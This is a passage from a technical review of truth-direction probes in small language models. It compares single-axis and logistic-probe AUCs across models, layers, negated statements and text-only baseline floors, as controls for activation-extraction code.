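| TinyLlama-1.1B | 13 of 22 | 62 | 0.748 | 0.831 | 0.083 |
| Granite-1b-a400m | 11 of 24 | 52 | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16 of 28 | 64 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 12 of 26 | 71 | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.098 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 12 of 26 | 69 | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.007 |
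| phi-2 (2.7B) | 17 of 32 | 75 | 0.694 | 0.759 | 0.065 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17 of 36 | 76 | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17 of 36 | 79 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.039 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 17 of 36 | 63 | 0.790 | 0.848 | 0.058 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 of 28 | 85 | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 |
| Granite-3b-a800m | 32 layers, best 20 | 68 | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 |

Vicidomini puts the sampling error of an AUC at about 0.022 for 250 pairs, so even the lowest score, 0.616 for OLMo-2-1B, is about five standard errors above chance. All fourteen models carry a signal about truth, but in the five smallest, the scores of true and false sentences overlap considerably. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, with an AUC of 0.705, a true sentence scores higher than a false one only about seven times in ten.

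Vicidomini plotted CounterFact activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B along the top three SVD directions and found no visible clusters. The two classes overlapped, and the distance between their centres was only 0.55 times their spread, even though the single axis had an AUC of about 0.79 on the same data.

### Size, training and know-rate

Within a family, larger models separate true from false statements better. The single-axis AUC rises from 0.705 to 0.792 to 0.831 across the three base Qwen2.5 models and from 0.690 to 0.785 between the two Llama-3.2 models. It also rises in the Granite models, but the increase of 0.020 is smaller than the sampling error. Full-probe scores rise with model size in all three families.

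Across model families, size is a poor predictor of single-axis AUC. TinyLlama-1.1B has a higher single-axis AUC than phi-2, which is more than twice as large. Qwen2.5-0.5B scores 0.089 higher than OLMo-2-1B with half as many parameters. TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-1B are close in size and share an architecture, and their full probes both score 0.831, but their single-axis AUCs differ by 0.058.

Further training can also change the single-axis AUC without changing the full-probe AUC much. Gemma-2-2b-it, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2b, has a single-axis AUC 0.099 higher than the base model's, but a full-probe AUC only 0.008 higher. The tuned model seems to contain much the same information, with more of it concentrated along one direction. Instruction tuning raised the single-axis AUC of Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.013, so an instruction-tuned model is not reliably a better choice for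 a control.

Vicidomini claims that within each family, the gap between the single axis and the full probe shrinks as know-rate rises. The table gives this claim little support:

- In the Qwen models, the gap grows from 0.057 to 0.058 to 0.062 as the number of known facts rises from 55 to 63 to 64. It then shrinks to 0.051 at 76 facts and 0.039 at 79.
- In Granite, it grows from 0.144 to 0.150 as known facts rise from 52 to 68.
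- In Gemma, the model with two more known facts has a gap of 0.098 instead of 0.007.
- In Llama-3.2, it shrinks from 0.141 to 0.118, as claimed.

OLMo and Phi have only one model each, so they can't test the claim. The exceptions in Qwen and Granite are too small to show that the opposite is true. In Gemma, the know-rates are practically equal, so something other than knowledge must account for the difference. Across all fourteen models, the correlation between known facts and the gap is about −0.07, which is practically zero, although Vicidomini warns against comparing know-rates between families.

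Know-rate is a better predictor of the scores themselves. The five Qwen models rank in the same order by known facts, single-axis AUC and full-probe AUC. Size could explain much of this, since larger models know more, but Qwen2.5-Coder-3B helps separate the two. It has the architecture of the 3B model but completed 63 facts, almost the same as the 1.5B model's 64. Its AUCs are also almost the same as the 1.5B model's, at 0.790 against 0.792 for the single axis and 0.848 against 0.854 for the full probe. This is one case, but it suggests that within the Qwen family, knowledge of the tested facts matters more than parameter count.

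This explanation doesn't fully account for OLMo-2-1B, which completed more facts than TinyLlama-1.1B but scored much lower on both measures. When Vicidomini fitted a separate axis to each kind of fact, only 13 of 33 kinds reached an AUC of 0.6 in OLMo-2-1B. A developer who ran a CounterFact control on this model could get a full-probe AUC of 0.644 even if their code were correct.

### Where in the model to read

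Vicidomini fitted a separate single axis to the attention output at the best layer, and in all fourteen models its AUC was higher than that of the residual stream, the usual place to extract activations. The attention output is one of two vectors that each layer adds to the residual stream. Attention moves information between tokens, while the other vector comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each token by itself.

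| Model | Residual stream, best layer | Attention output, same layer | Residual stream, three layers later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.700 | 0.785 | not reported |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.821 | 0.551 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.612 | 0.674 | 0.555 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.752 | 0.849 | 0.574 |
| Granite-1b-a400m | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.607 |

The first two columns of scores are averages over five ways of dividing the pairs, so they differ slightly from the scores in the fourteen-model table. In all of these five models except Llama-3.2-1B, the single axis for the attention output scores higher than the full probe for the residual stream. The full-probe scores are therefore not an upper limit on what a small model's activations contain.

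Separation also fades quickly after the best layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, the AUC drops from 0.690 to 0.551 within three layers, even though Vicidomini fitted a new axis to the later layer. Marks and Tegmark found little variation across a wide range of middle layers, but their models were much deeper. Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 layers, so three layers are almost a fifth of its depth. A control in a small model is therefore more sensitive to reading the wrong layer. This helps catch errors, but the researcher has to search all layers before calling a result a failure.

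The preprint numbers layers inconsistently, so copying its best layer is risky. The main table lists layer 16 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and layer 8 for Llama-3.2-1B, while later tables list layers 15 and 7 for the same models. It may be that only one of the two counts includes the embeddings.

### Familiar facts and obscure facts

The scores are much higher when the facts are easy. On the 45 hand-written pairs, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a single-axis AUC of 0.938 and a full-probe AUC of 0.989, compared with 0.792 and 0.854 on CounterFact. The hand-written pairs concern capitals, chemical symbols, authors and currencies, while CounterFact includes facts such as the mother tongue of a minor historical figure. The model completed only 32 percent of the CounterFact prompts it was given.

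The small sample can't explain the difference. The single-axis scores differ by 0.146, while the sampling error for an AUC of 0.938 from 45 pairs is about 0.03 by a standard approximation. A shortage of training data can't explain it either, since the full probe did better on the familiar facts with 72 training sentences than on CounterFact with 400.

Vicidomini attributes the contrast to what the model knows, which is plausible but not certain. The hand-written pairs cover only a few kinds of facts, while CounterFact covers dozens, and a single direction has to work for all of them. A single direction did even worse when Vicidomini mixed two datasets. The evidence that the model knows the familiar facts is also informal, because it comes from a handful of prompts. A cleaner test would take one kind of fact, such as capitals, and compare those the model can complete with those it cannot.

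The results for Qwen2.5-0.5B show the same pattern. The full probe has an AUC of 0.762 on CounterFact, while the logistic probe in *Tutorial* is 95.6 percent accurate on cities. With equal numbers of true and false statements and similar error rates for both, that accuracy implies an AUC of at least 0.91. The cities probe had about three times as many training statements and only one sentence template, so familiarity is not the only difference. All these differences favour the curated set as a control. At least for this model, a low score from a logistic probe on cities would be hard to explain except by faulty code, whereas a low score on CounterFact is only weak evidence of it.

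### How the signal grows with size and labels

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) reports a much larger set of measurements, with up to a million labelled examples per model. Wu and Wei built minimal pairs from Wikidata5M, a collection of facts about people, places and organisations, by replacing the correct answer with one that is true of someone else. For example, the false version of "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" has "United States Marine Corps" instead. Many of these facts are at least as obscure as those in CounterFact.

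Their main probe reads every token at every layer. In the seven base Qwen2.5 models, its AUC rose from about 0.82 at 0.5B to 0.944 at 72B. Wu and Wei describe the error, which is one minus the AUC, with the formula

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of size cuts the error by about 14 percent. The formula gives an AUC of 0.85 at 1B, 0.88 at 3B and 0.90 at 7B.

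No model's error was more than 0.012 from this curve, so there was no sudden failure below 7B, and the difference between 1B and 7B is modest. However, these results come from a full probe with a very large training set, and a single direction could behave differently. Wu and Wei found the same type of curve in four other families, but the reduction per doubling ranged from 7 percent in Ministral-3 to 24 percent in Qwen3.5.

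Small models differ more from large ones in how many labels the probe needs. Wu and Wei measured how many it takes to cover half the distance from chance to the model's best score. For the all-layer probe, the answer was 8,200 labels at 0.5B and only 240 at 72B. If D is the number of labels and D₀ the number needed for half the distance, the share covered is

D / (D + D₀)

With 400 labels, the all-layer probe on the 0.5B model would have an AUC of roughly 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. A developer would probably mistake this for a bug, even though the activations could be correct.

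A probe that reads all 24 layers, with 896 numbers each, has 21,504 weights to fit, so it tends to need more labels than a probe on one layer, which has 896 weights. In every family, Wu and Wei's single-layer probe approached its best score with fewer labels than the all-layer probe, though the all-layer probe overtook it when labels were plentiful. The curated datasets have only a few hundred or a few thousand statements, so probing one layer at a time is safer.

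Newer small models may need fewer labels too. Wu and Wei also fitted the formula D₀ = c/√N to each model family, where c is 3,400 for Qwen2.5 and 400 for Qwen3.5. By this formula, a 0.8B model from the newer family would need about 450 labels to cover half the distance. The formula is only approximate for the smallest models. For Qwen2.5-0.5B it gives about 4,800, but Wu and Wei found 8,200 when they fitted that model separately.

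### Other probes at 1.5 billion parameters

In *DePass*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report a higher score for a similar model, but on a different task. They trained one logistic probe per layer on prompts made from CounterFact and TruthfulQA. They summarize the results for all their Llama and Qwen models together, including Qwen-2-1.5B-Instruct, and report that accuracy often exceeded 90 percent in the middle and later layers.

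Their prompts typically supplied a piece of information, asked a question about it and ended with "The answer is:". The probe read the activation at the end of that phrase, not at the end of the statement under test. Qwen-2-1.5B-Instruct answered 44.04 percent of the CounterFact questions correctly without any information and 3.51 percent after false information. After false information, the model was therefore usually about to repeat the falsehood at the final token, and a probe could detect a conflict between the prompt and the model's memory.

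Hong and colleagues describe one type of TruthfulQA prompt with false information and another with no information. If these were the two classes, the probe could have separated them just by detecting whether the prompt contained an information line. Their result supports the idea that linear probes can work at 1.5B parameters, but it is not a benchmark for a control that uses plain statements.

In an older comparison, published as *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on the final layers of GPT2-XL, a 1.5B model that OpenAI released in 2019, and GPT-J, a 6B model. They also queried each model directly by comparing the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. The datasets were BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no questions, SciQ, which contains science exam questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and CREAK, which contains true and false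 claims written by paid online workers.

| Dataset | GPT2-XL, asked directly | GPT2-XL, probe | GPT-J, asked directly | GPT-J, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% |

CREAK is the closest of the three to a true/false dataset. The probe on GPT2-XL was 63.5 percent accurate, well below the probe on GPT-J. The tutorial reports much higher accuracy on statements about cities, using a newer model one-third the size of GPT2-XL. The age of the model is one possible reason for that difference, and another is that CREAK's claims are more varied than a single template about cities.

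When Liu and colleagues asked both models directly whether CREAK statements were true, the answers were close to guessing, although the probes did better. A model's activations can therefore carry some information about whether a statement is true even when the model fails to label it correctly. Before running a control, it is more informative to check whether a small model can complete the facts than whether it can judge them.

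## Tests with negated statements

Affirmative statements can be turned into a harder test by inserting "not" and swapping the labels. But a probe trained on affirmative statements can score at chance on negated ones, or far below it, even when every activation is correct. If a pipeline has passed on affirmative statements, a low score on negated ones does not by itself show an extraction error.

Bürger and colleagues trace the problem to a 2024 article by Levinstein and Herrmann, who examined a small neural network classifier that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on a language model's activations for affirmative statements. It classified such statements accurately but failed on negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. Bao and colleagues question this conclusion. They suspect that transfer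 depends more on the language model than on the probe, which fits their finding that probes transfer better in more capable models.

### A feature that "not" reverses

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the misleading feature might be "close association", such as that between "Beijing" and "China". In cities, the true statements contain associated names and the false ones don't. The reverse holds in neg_cities, where "The city of Paris is not in France" is false although the two names are associated. A probe that detects association would therefore classify cities correctly and get neg_cities almost entirely wrong.

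There is some indirect evidence that models compute quantities like association. The log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for the Spanish translations. For the negated versions, the correlations are −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates "France" as the most probable country. Probes trained only to tell likely from unlikely text were accurate on the Spanish translations but did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated. Text probability is not the same as association, but these results show that a feature that tracks truth in one dataset can track falsehood in its negated version.

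If this account is right, training on both polarities should help, because association then no longer predicts the label. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on cities and neg_cities together transferred better than probes trained on cities alone, mostly because they did better on the negated Spanish translations. However, the difference-in-means probe on the 70B model did poorly after training on both sets, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

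### General and polarity-sensitive directions

Bürger and colleagues turned the idea of two competing features into a formula. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. If μ is the mean activation of the dataset that a statement belongs to, they approximate the statement's activation by

μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

and choose t_G and t_P to minimise the squared error. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both polarities. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does so only for affirmative statements and runs the opposite way for negated ones.

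| Statement | τ | p | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The city of Paris is in Poland. | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| The city of Paris is not in Poland. | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column is 1 whenever the city is in the country named, with or without "not" in the statement. On these datasets, one would therefore expect a direction for close association to look like t_P. Despite its name, t_P doesn't separate affirmative statements from negated ones, since τp averages zero within each polarity if half the statements are true. Bürger and colleagues fit a separate direction for that.

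A researcher who has only affirmative statements finds the affirmative truth direction, t_A, and one who has only negated statements finds the negated truth direction, t_N. Taking each as a difference in means and putting p = 1 and p = −1 into the formula gives

t_A = 2(t_G + t_P)
t_N = 2(t_G − t_P)

so t_G points along t_A + t_N, and t_P along t_A − t_N. The product of t_A and t_N is 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²), the same expression as for the number comparisons in LLaMA-2. When t_P is the longer of the two, t_A ranks negated statements in reverse order. When they are equally long, t_A and t_N are perpendicular and t_A says nothing about negated statements.

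In LLaMA3-8B, Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions on all topics but one and tested them on the topic left out. Along t_G, the AUC was close to 1 for both polarities. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. They found the same two directions in five other models, the smallest with seven billion parameters. *Social Priors* (2026) reports an AUC of 1.0 within each polarity in the larger Qwen3-32B, using a t_G fitted to cities, Spanish translations and their negations.

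A high score for t_G is limited evidence of a single truth feature, because a model that handled affirmative and negated sentences in unrelated ways could also produce one. If t_A and t_N were perpendicular and equally long, their sum would still have a cosine of 0.71 with each and would separate true from false in both kinds of sentence. Testing the direction on sentence types that were not used to fit it gives better evidence. Bürger and colleagues found that a direction trained on affirmative and negated statements also separated true from false in statements joined by "and" or "or".

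They also removed t_G and t_P from the activations and found that a new direction could still separate true from false statements in the cities dataset. They infer that some features correlate with truth only within one topic. A control that trains and tests only on cities can therefore pass regardless of how t_A and t_N are related.

### The polarity test in Qwen2.5-1.5B

Vicidomini ran the test on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. He wrote each fact in four forms: affirmative and true, affirmative and false, negated and true, and negated and false. He computed t_A and t_N as differences in means and tested them on facts left out of the fit. He took the activations from layer 14, which he chose using only affirmative statements.

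| Direction | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| t_A | affirmative statements | 0.981 |
| t_A | negated statements | 0.079 |
| t_G | negated statements | 0.954 |

The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415, an angle of about 115 degrees.

The second and third rows use the same model, layer and kind of statement, and differ only in direction. Faulty extraction cannot explain the 0.079, because faulty activations would not yield 0.954 along another direction. The truth of negated statements can be read from this model's activations, but not along the direction derived from affirmative statements.

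This result comes from one layer of one model, and Vicidomini doesn't give the number of facts. The evidence for smaller models is only partial. The lmprobe tutorial's high accuracy on neg_cities suggests that true and false negated statements can be separated in Qwen2.5-0.5B too, unless the labels can be predicted from wording alone. But the tutorial doesn't test transfer between affirmative and negated statements.

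### What happens when the polarities are pooled

A developer might put affirmative and negated statements into one dataset, perhaps to make the control more demanding. Suppose that t_A and t_N each have length 1 and that their cosine is c. With equal numbers of each kind of statement, the mean of all true statements lies halfway between the two true means, and likewise for the false ones. The pooled difference in means is therefore (t_A + t_N)/2, and its length is

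√((1 + c)/2)

The part that cancels in the pooled mean is (t_A − t_N)/2, with length

√((1 − c)/2)

For c = −0.415, the first length is √0.2925, or 0.54, and the second is √0.7075, or 0.84. The pooled direction keeps only 54 percent of the distance between true and false statements that either polarity shows by itself. The polarity-sensitive part has 84 percent. (The two add up to more than 100 percent because they are perpendicular, so it is their squares that add up to 1.)

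How much this lowers the AUC depends on how widely the statements scatter. If the scores are normally distributed and the scatter is the same in every direction, an AUC of 0.981 falls to about 0.87. Vicidomini's AUC of 0.954 for t_G on negated statements is higher than that, so the scatter along t_G is probably smaller in his data. The drop is slightly smaller for a weaker signal. By the same calculation, an AUC of 0.705, which the single axis of Qwen2.5-0.5B had on CounterFact, would fall to about 0.61.

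A plot can be more misleading than the score. With t_G as the first coordinate and t_P as the second, and with each dataset centred on zero, the four groups have these means:

| Group | Along t_G | Along t_P |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Affirmative, false | −0.27 | −0.42 |
| Negated, true | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| Negated, false | −0.27 | 0.42 |

The variance between groups is 2.4 times as large along t_P as along t_G. If nothing else in the data varied more, the top principal component would follow t_P. Affirmative true statements would then cluster with negated false ones at one end, and affirmative false statements with negated true ones at the other. Colouring the points by truth would show two clusters, each half true and half false, and a researcher might well conclude that the code had scrambled the labels.

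Bürger and colleagues found that the two directions together account for only about 10 percent of the variance in the raw activations of LLaMA3-8B. An ordinary plot of pooled statements may therefore show no clusters even if the model has a clear t_G.

Pooling harms the single axis most, because that axis maximises the sum of squared differences within pairs. For one affirmative and one negated pair with differences t_A and t_N, that sum is 1.4 along t_P and 0.6 along t_G, so the fit gives t_P. Vicidomini observed this at layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the axis fitted to pairs of both polarities had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and 0.157 with t_G.

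He presents this as a success because the method recovered t_P without polarity labels, but it would fail as a truth control. If the axis lies along t_P, affirmative and negated pairs differ along it by equal amounts in opposite directions. Whichever end the code labels as true, it scores one polarity backwards, so the average of the two AUCs is near 0.5. Using t_A on both polarities gives a similar average of 0.53, from 0.981 and 0.079.

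A logistic probe trained on both polarities is a safer choice. After Bürger and colleagues subtracted each dataset's mean, such a probe separated true from false statements in LLaMA3-8B about as well as t_G did. They also found that affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds. A threshold learned on other topics misclassified about 200 false statements in cities and no true ones, although the AUC for that dataset was 1.0. Pooled accuracy can therefore be low because of the threshold alone, so computing the AUC for each polarity is worthwhile before looking for a bug.

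### Why an AUC near 0 is evidence of signal

Reversing the sign of the direction changes the AUC from 0.079 to 0.921. If activations were paired with statements at random, the AUC would be near 0.5 with either sign. Even with only 20 true and 20 false statements, the standard error of a chance AUC is about 0.09, so 0.079 is more than four standard errors below chance. The activations must therefore carry information about which names belong together, and the code must have matched the activations to the right statements.

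That is most of what the control has to show for someone testing extraction code. Someone building a lie detector would also need the direction to mean the same thing in every sentence.

The first explanation to rule out is a labeling error, since a developer who inserts "not" into a dataset may forget to swap the labels. In a model where t_G dominates, this mistake turns a good score on negated statements into one near 0. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it would turn 0.079 into 0.921, which looks like excellent transfer. A high score on negated statements in a small model therefore doesn't prove that the labels are right, but reading a few of them takes only a minute.

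An AUC near 0.5 on negated statements is much harder to interpret. The activations could be scrambled, but correct code also gives this result when t_A and t_N are perpendicular. Training a new probe on the negated statements helps distinguish these cases. The new probe should do well if the activations are sound and the model represents the facts, but it would stay at chance if the activations are scrambled.

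### How transfer changes with depth

The relation between t_A and t_N also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained probes at every layer of four instruction-tuned models with two to nine billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on cities was almost perfect on held-out cities from layer 4 onward, but it reversed the order of true and false statements in neg_cities until layer 10. A researcher could not have detected this reversal from the affirmative scores alone.

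The paper measured how much of the truth-related variance each of the two directions explains in this model:

| Layer | Share along t_P | Share along t_G |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |

By layer 16, t_G explains more than t_P, whose share is falling. If t_A and t_N are equally long, these shares imply a cosine between them of roughly −0.58 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. In LLaMA-2-13B, the two directions also go from opposed to perpendicular to aligned. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model first computes something like close association, and that a more abstract feature, which correlates with truth in both datasets, becomes more prominent later.

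*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* uses these measurements to argue against Bürger and colleagues, who studied LLaMA3-8B at layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong. The paper concludes that the two-dimensional picture describes a temporary stage in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions. This seems right about depth, though the formula still works at other layers, with different lengths for t_G and t_P.

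The best layer for a control that uses affirmative statements can be a poor one for testing transfer to negated statements. Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there relative to their scatter. This is a sensible criterion, but a direction fitted to affirmative statements at that layer should be close to useless on negated ones. Vicidomini chose his layer using affirmative statements, and the results for negated statements were reversed there.

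Vicidomini's cosine of −0.415 at layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B falls between the two values implied for Llama-3.1-8B at layers 7 and 12. But layer 14 is halfway through the Qwen model, and t_G is already the stronger direction halfway through Llama-3.1-8B. In the smaller model, t_G may become the stronger direction at a later layer or not at all, and a result from one layer isn't enough to tell which.

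*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports consistently strong transfer among the cities dataset, its negations and its conjunctions in all four models tested, including Gemma-2-2b-it and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A probe trained on one polarity can therefore work on the other at two billion parameters, given a suitable layer. It is unknown whether this holds for smaller models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, so a control that requires this transfer might fail even when the extraction code is correct.

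Plotting the AUC on negated statements at every layer avoids having to choose a layer in advance. Scrambled activations would be unlikely to produce a curve that starts near 0.5, drops towards 0 and then climbs above 0.5, or one that drops and stays low. The second curve would be expected from a small model that represents association but not truth.

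## What the wording alone gives away

When a statement's label can be predicted from its wording alone, broken code can pass a truth control. Sound code can also fail the control if topic, phrasing or the final word makes the activations vary so much that the truth direction is hard to find.

### Text-only floors

*How High Is 0.6?*, an October 2026 preprint by an independent researcher, measures how much the words give away. It describes each statement by its single words, its pairs of adjacent words and its runs of two to four characters, with less weight on those that occur in many statements. It then trains several classifiers on this description, picks the best one on part of the training data and scores it once on the test statements. That score is the text-only floor. The preprint compares it with a probe's score through the ratio

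(probe − floor) / (1 − floor)

which is 0 if the probe does no better than the wording and 1 if the probe is perfect.

The table compares the floors, with their 95 percent intervals, to the accuracies from the lmprobe tutorial on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The two analyses used different random splits, so small differences between the columns are not meaningful.

| Dataset | Text-only floor | Probe on Qwen2.5-0.5B |
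|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.46 (0.40–0.52) | 0.956 |
| neg_cities | 0.45 (0.39–0.50) | 0.966 |
| sp_en_trans | 0.65 (0.52–0.76) | 1.00 |
| neg_sp_en_trans | 0.49 (0.38–0.62) | 1.00 |
| larger_than | 0.99 (0.97–1.00) | 1.00 |
| smaller_than | 0.97 (0.96–0.99) | 1.00 |
| companies_true_false | 0.53 (0.46–0.59) | not tested |
| common_claim_true_false | 0.62 (0.59–0.65) | not tested |
| counterfact_true_false | 0.53 (0.52–0.54) | not tested |

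On cities and neg_cities, the wording doesn't predict whether a statement is true. An accuracy above 95 percent in a 0.5B model must therefore come from something the model learned in training, as a positive control requires. On the Spanish translations, accuracy from the wording alone is somewhat above chance, though the interval is wide because the dataset has only 354 statements. The probe's accuracy is still far higher.

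The number comparisons are a different matter. Take only the tens, and let x be the tens of the first number and y those of the second. The single words in a statement give x + y, and word pairs such as "than seventy" give y. A linear classifier can therefore compute

(x + y) − 2y = x − y

which is positive when the first number is larger. The units work in the same way through pairs such as "one is". Nothing in this calculation requires a trained language model. If a program failed to load the trained weights and ran the model with random ones, its vectors might still carry enough about the number words to pass. A developer who wants a control for extraction code should leave both number datasets out, even though they give the highest scores.

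CommonClaim, a collection of claims that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled, has a floor of 0.62. Its sentences vary in style, some opening with phrases such as "Contrary to popular belief", and a classifier can learn which styles go with which label. The CounterFact floor of 0.53 is only slightly above chance, but reliably so. If the classifier's scores were normally distributed, that floor would correspond to an AUC of about 0.54. The lowest single-axis AUC among the small models, 0.616 for OLMo-2-1B, is only a little higher.

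A floor is only an estimate, since a better text classifier might score higher, but it can still change how a published result is interpreted. *How High Is 0.6?* reports floors between 0.92 and 0.98 for probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations. The published probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98, about as well as the word counter that set the floors.

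### When a cue reverses between datasets

Transfer tests usually remove wording cues, because the words that predict truth in one dataset are absent or uninformative in another. To measure the cues that remain, *How High Is 0.6?* trains the text classifier on the same source dataset as the activation probe and tests it on the same target. The probe accuracies come from Marks and Tegmark's published results for difference-in-means directions in LLaMA-2.

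| Trained on | Tested on | Text-only floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| larger_than + smaller_than | sp_en_trans | 0.49 (0.44–0.55) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| cities + neg_cities | neg_sp_en_trans | 0.50 (0.45–0.55) | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| cities | neg_cities | 0.35 (0.32–0.37) | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| larger_than | smaller_than | 0.00 (0.00–0.00) | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, the probes are nearly perfect even though the wording doesn't help distinguish true statements from false ones. By the ratio above, the probes cover 92 to 98 percent of the distance between the floor and a perfect score. This is the best evidence that the LLaMA-2 results are not an effect of wording. It also means that number words are acceptable as training data, as long as the test statements are about something else.

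The other two floors are below chance because the classifier learns a rule on one dataset and applies it to another where the rule is wrong. If a cue points to the right answer in a fraction a of the source statements and has the opposite meaning in the target, a classifier that follows it is right on a fraction 1 − a of the target statements. For example, a classifier trained on larger_than learns to answer "true" when x − y is positive. In smaller_than, a positive difference means "false", so the classifier's accuracy drops from nearly 100% to nearly 0%.

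The reversal from cities to neg_cities has another cause. The wording of cities contains no general rule to learn, and none of the text classifiers was informative on held-out cities. The preprint used the one that did marginally best, a classifier based on decision trees, which memorised some of the city–country pairs when fitted to the full training set. Each of those pairs recurs in neg_cities with "not" and the opposite label. If the classifier gets the memorised pairs wrong and guesses the rest, an accuracy of 0.35 means that it memorised about 30 percent of all the pairs, because (1 − 0.30)/2 = 0.35. A linear text classifier, which memorised less, scored 0.47, close to chance.

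The 70B probe's accuracy of 0.37 on neg_cities is close to this floor, but that may be a coincidence. A difference-in-means direction averages over all the statements, so it can hardly memorise single pairs. The association between a city and its country more likely explains the result.

When a floor is this far below chance, the ratio isn't meaningful, so the preprint compares the probe directly with the floor and with chance. Developers can treat an AUC near 0 as evidence of sound extraction for facts about the world, where the reversed signal has to come from the model, but not for transfer from larger_than to smaller_than, where the words alone produce a complete reversal.

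### The final word

The last word of a statement can predict its label if some answers are true more often than others. Suppose a dataset has 100 cities in 50 countries, ten of them in China. Each city appears in one true and one false statement. If each false statement names a wrong country chosen uniformly at random, about two false statements will end in "China", compared with ten true ones. A classifier that answers "true" to every statement ending in "China" is then right about ten times out of twelve.

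Marks and Tegmark avoided this by sampling false countries in proportion to how often each appears in the true statements. In the example, nine or ten false statements would then end in "China", and the word would be almost useless for predicting the label. The floor of 0.46 for cities suggests that the method works. Anyone who writes new statements for a small model should sample the false answers in the same way. If a list of famous capitals took its false answers evenly from all the world's countries, the label would often be easy to guess from the country alone.

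If the code reads the activation at the final word of each statement, the statements can cluster by that word even when the labels are balanced. Reading at a closing period avoids most of this clustering.

With minimal pairs, the period also fixes the layer-0 AUC at 0.500. Without the period, Vicidomini's layer-0 AUCs ranged from 0.480 to 0.549 across six models, with an average of 0.534, so a developer has no fixed value to compare with. A layer-0 AUC of 0.54 could come from the answer words or from code that reads a later layer than intended.

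The exact value of 0.500 also depends on how a model encodes position. Llama and Qwen models handle position inside the attention calculation, so the period's starting vector is the same wherever it appears. GPT-2 models add a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. If the true answer has one token and the false answer has two, the periods are at different positions and have different starting vectors, even though the code is correct.

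Leaving out the period also makes the results look better than they are. In Vicidomini's six models, the gap between the full probe and the single axis shrank from 0.094 to 0.016 on average. In one model it disappeared, and in another the single axis did slightly better. Vicidomini attributes the smaller gap to the identity of the answer word, which lies along a single direction of the embedding space. A developer might instead take it as a sign that truth occupies one direction.

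That explanation is only partly convincing. A layer-0 AUC of 0.534 means that the word's identity alone predicts very little about truth. Most of the separation at later layers must come from something the model computes at the answer word, perhaps how unlikely the word was in context. The two choices clearly measure different things, though, since the axes fitted with and without the period had a cosine of 0.474, an angle of about 62 degrees. A direction fitted at the answer word is therefore a poor reference for code that reads at the period.

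### The probability of the text

A language model assigns each statement a probability, and true statements are often more probable than false ones. The correlations that Marks and Tegmark found between truth and LLaMA-2-70B's log probabilities are easier to judge when converted into an AUC. If half the statements are true and the log probabilities in each class are normally distributed with the same spread, a correlation r corresponds to

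AUC = Φ(√2 · r / √(1 − r²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

| Dataset | Correlation with truth | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| sp_en_trans | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| neg_cities | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| neg_sp_en_trans | −0.89 | 0.003 |

On the affirmative datasets, then, a single number per statement, the model's surprise, would separate true from false almost perfectly. A probe that had learned only surprise would get the same score as one that had learned truth. On the negated datasets, the surprise probe would rank most statements backwards, for the reason given in the discussion of negation.

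To distinguish truth from plausibility, Marks and Tegmark made a dataset called "likely", with 10,000 texts that make no factual claim of interest. They let LLaMA-13B write freely for up to 100 tokens, then chose either its most probable or its hundredth most probable token as the last one. Probes trained on these texts did worse than chance on some truth datasets, so Marks and Tegmark concluded that the models represent something about truth beyond plausibility.

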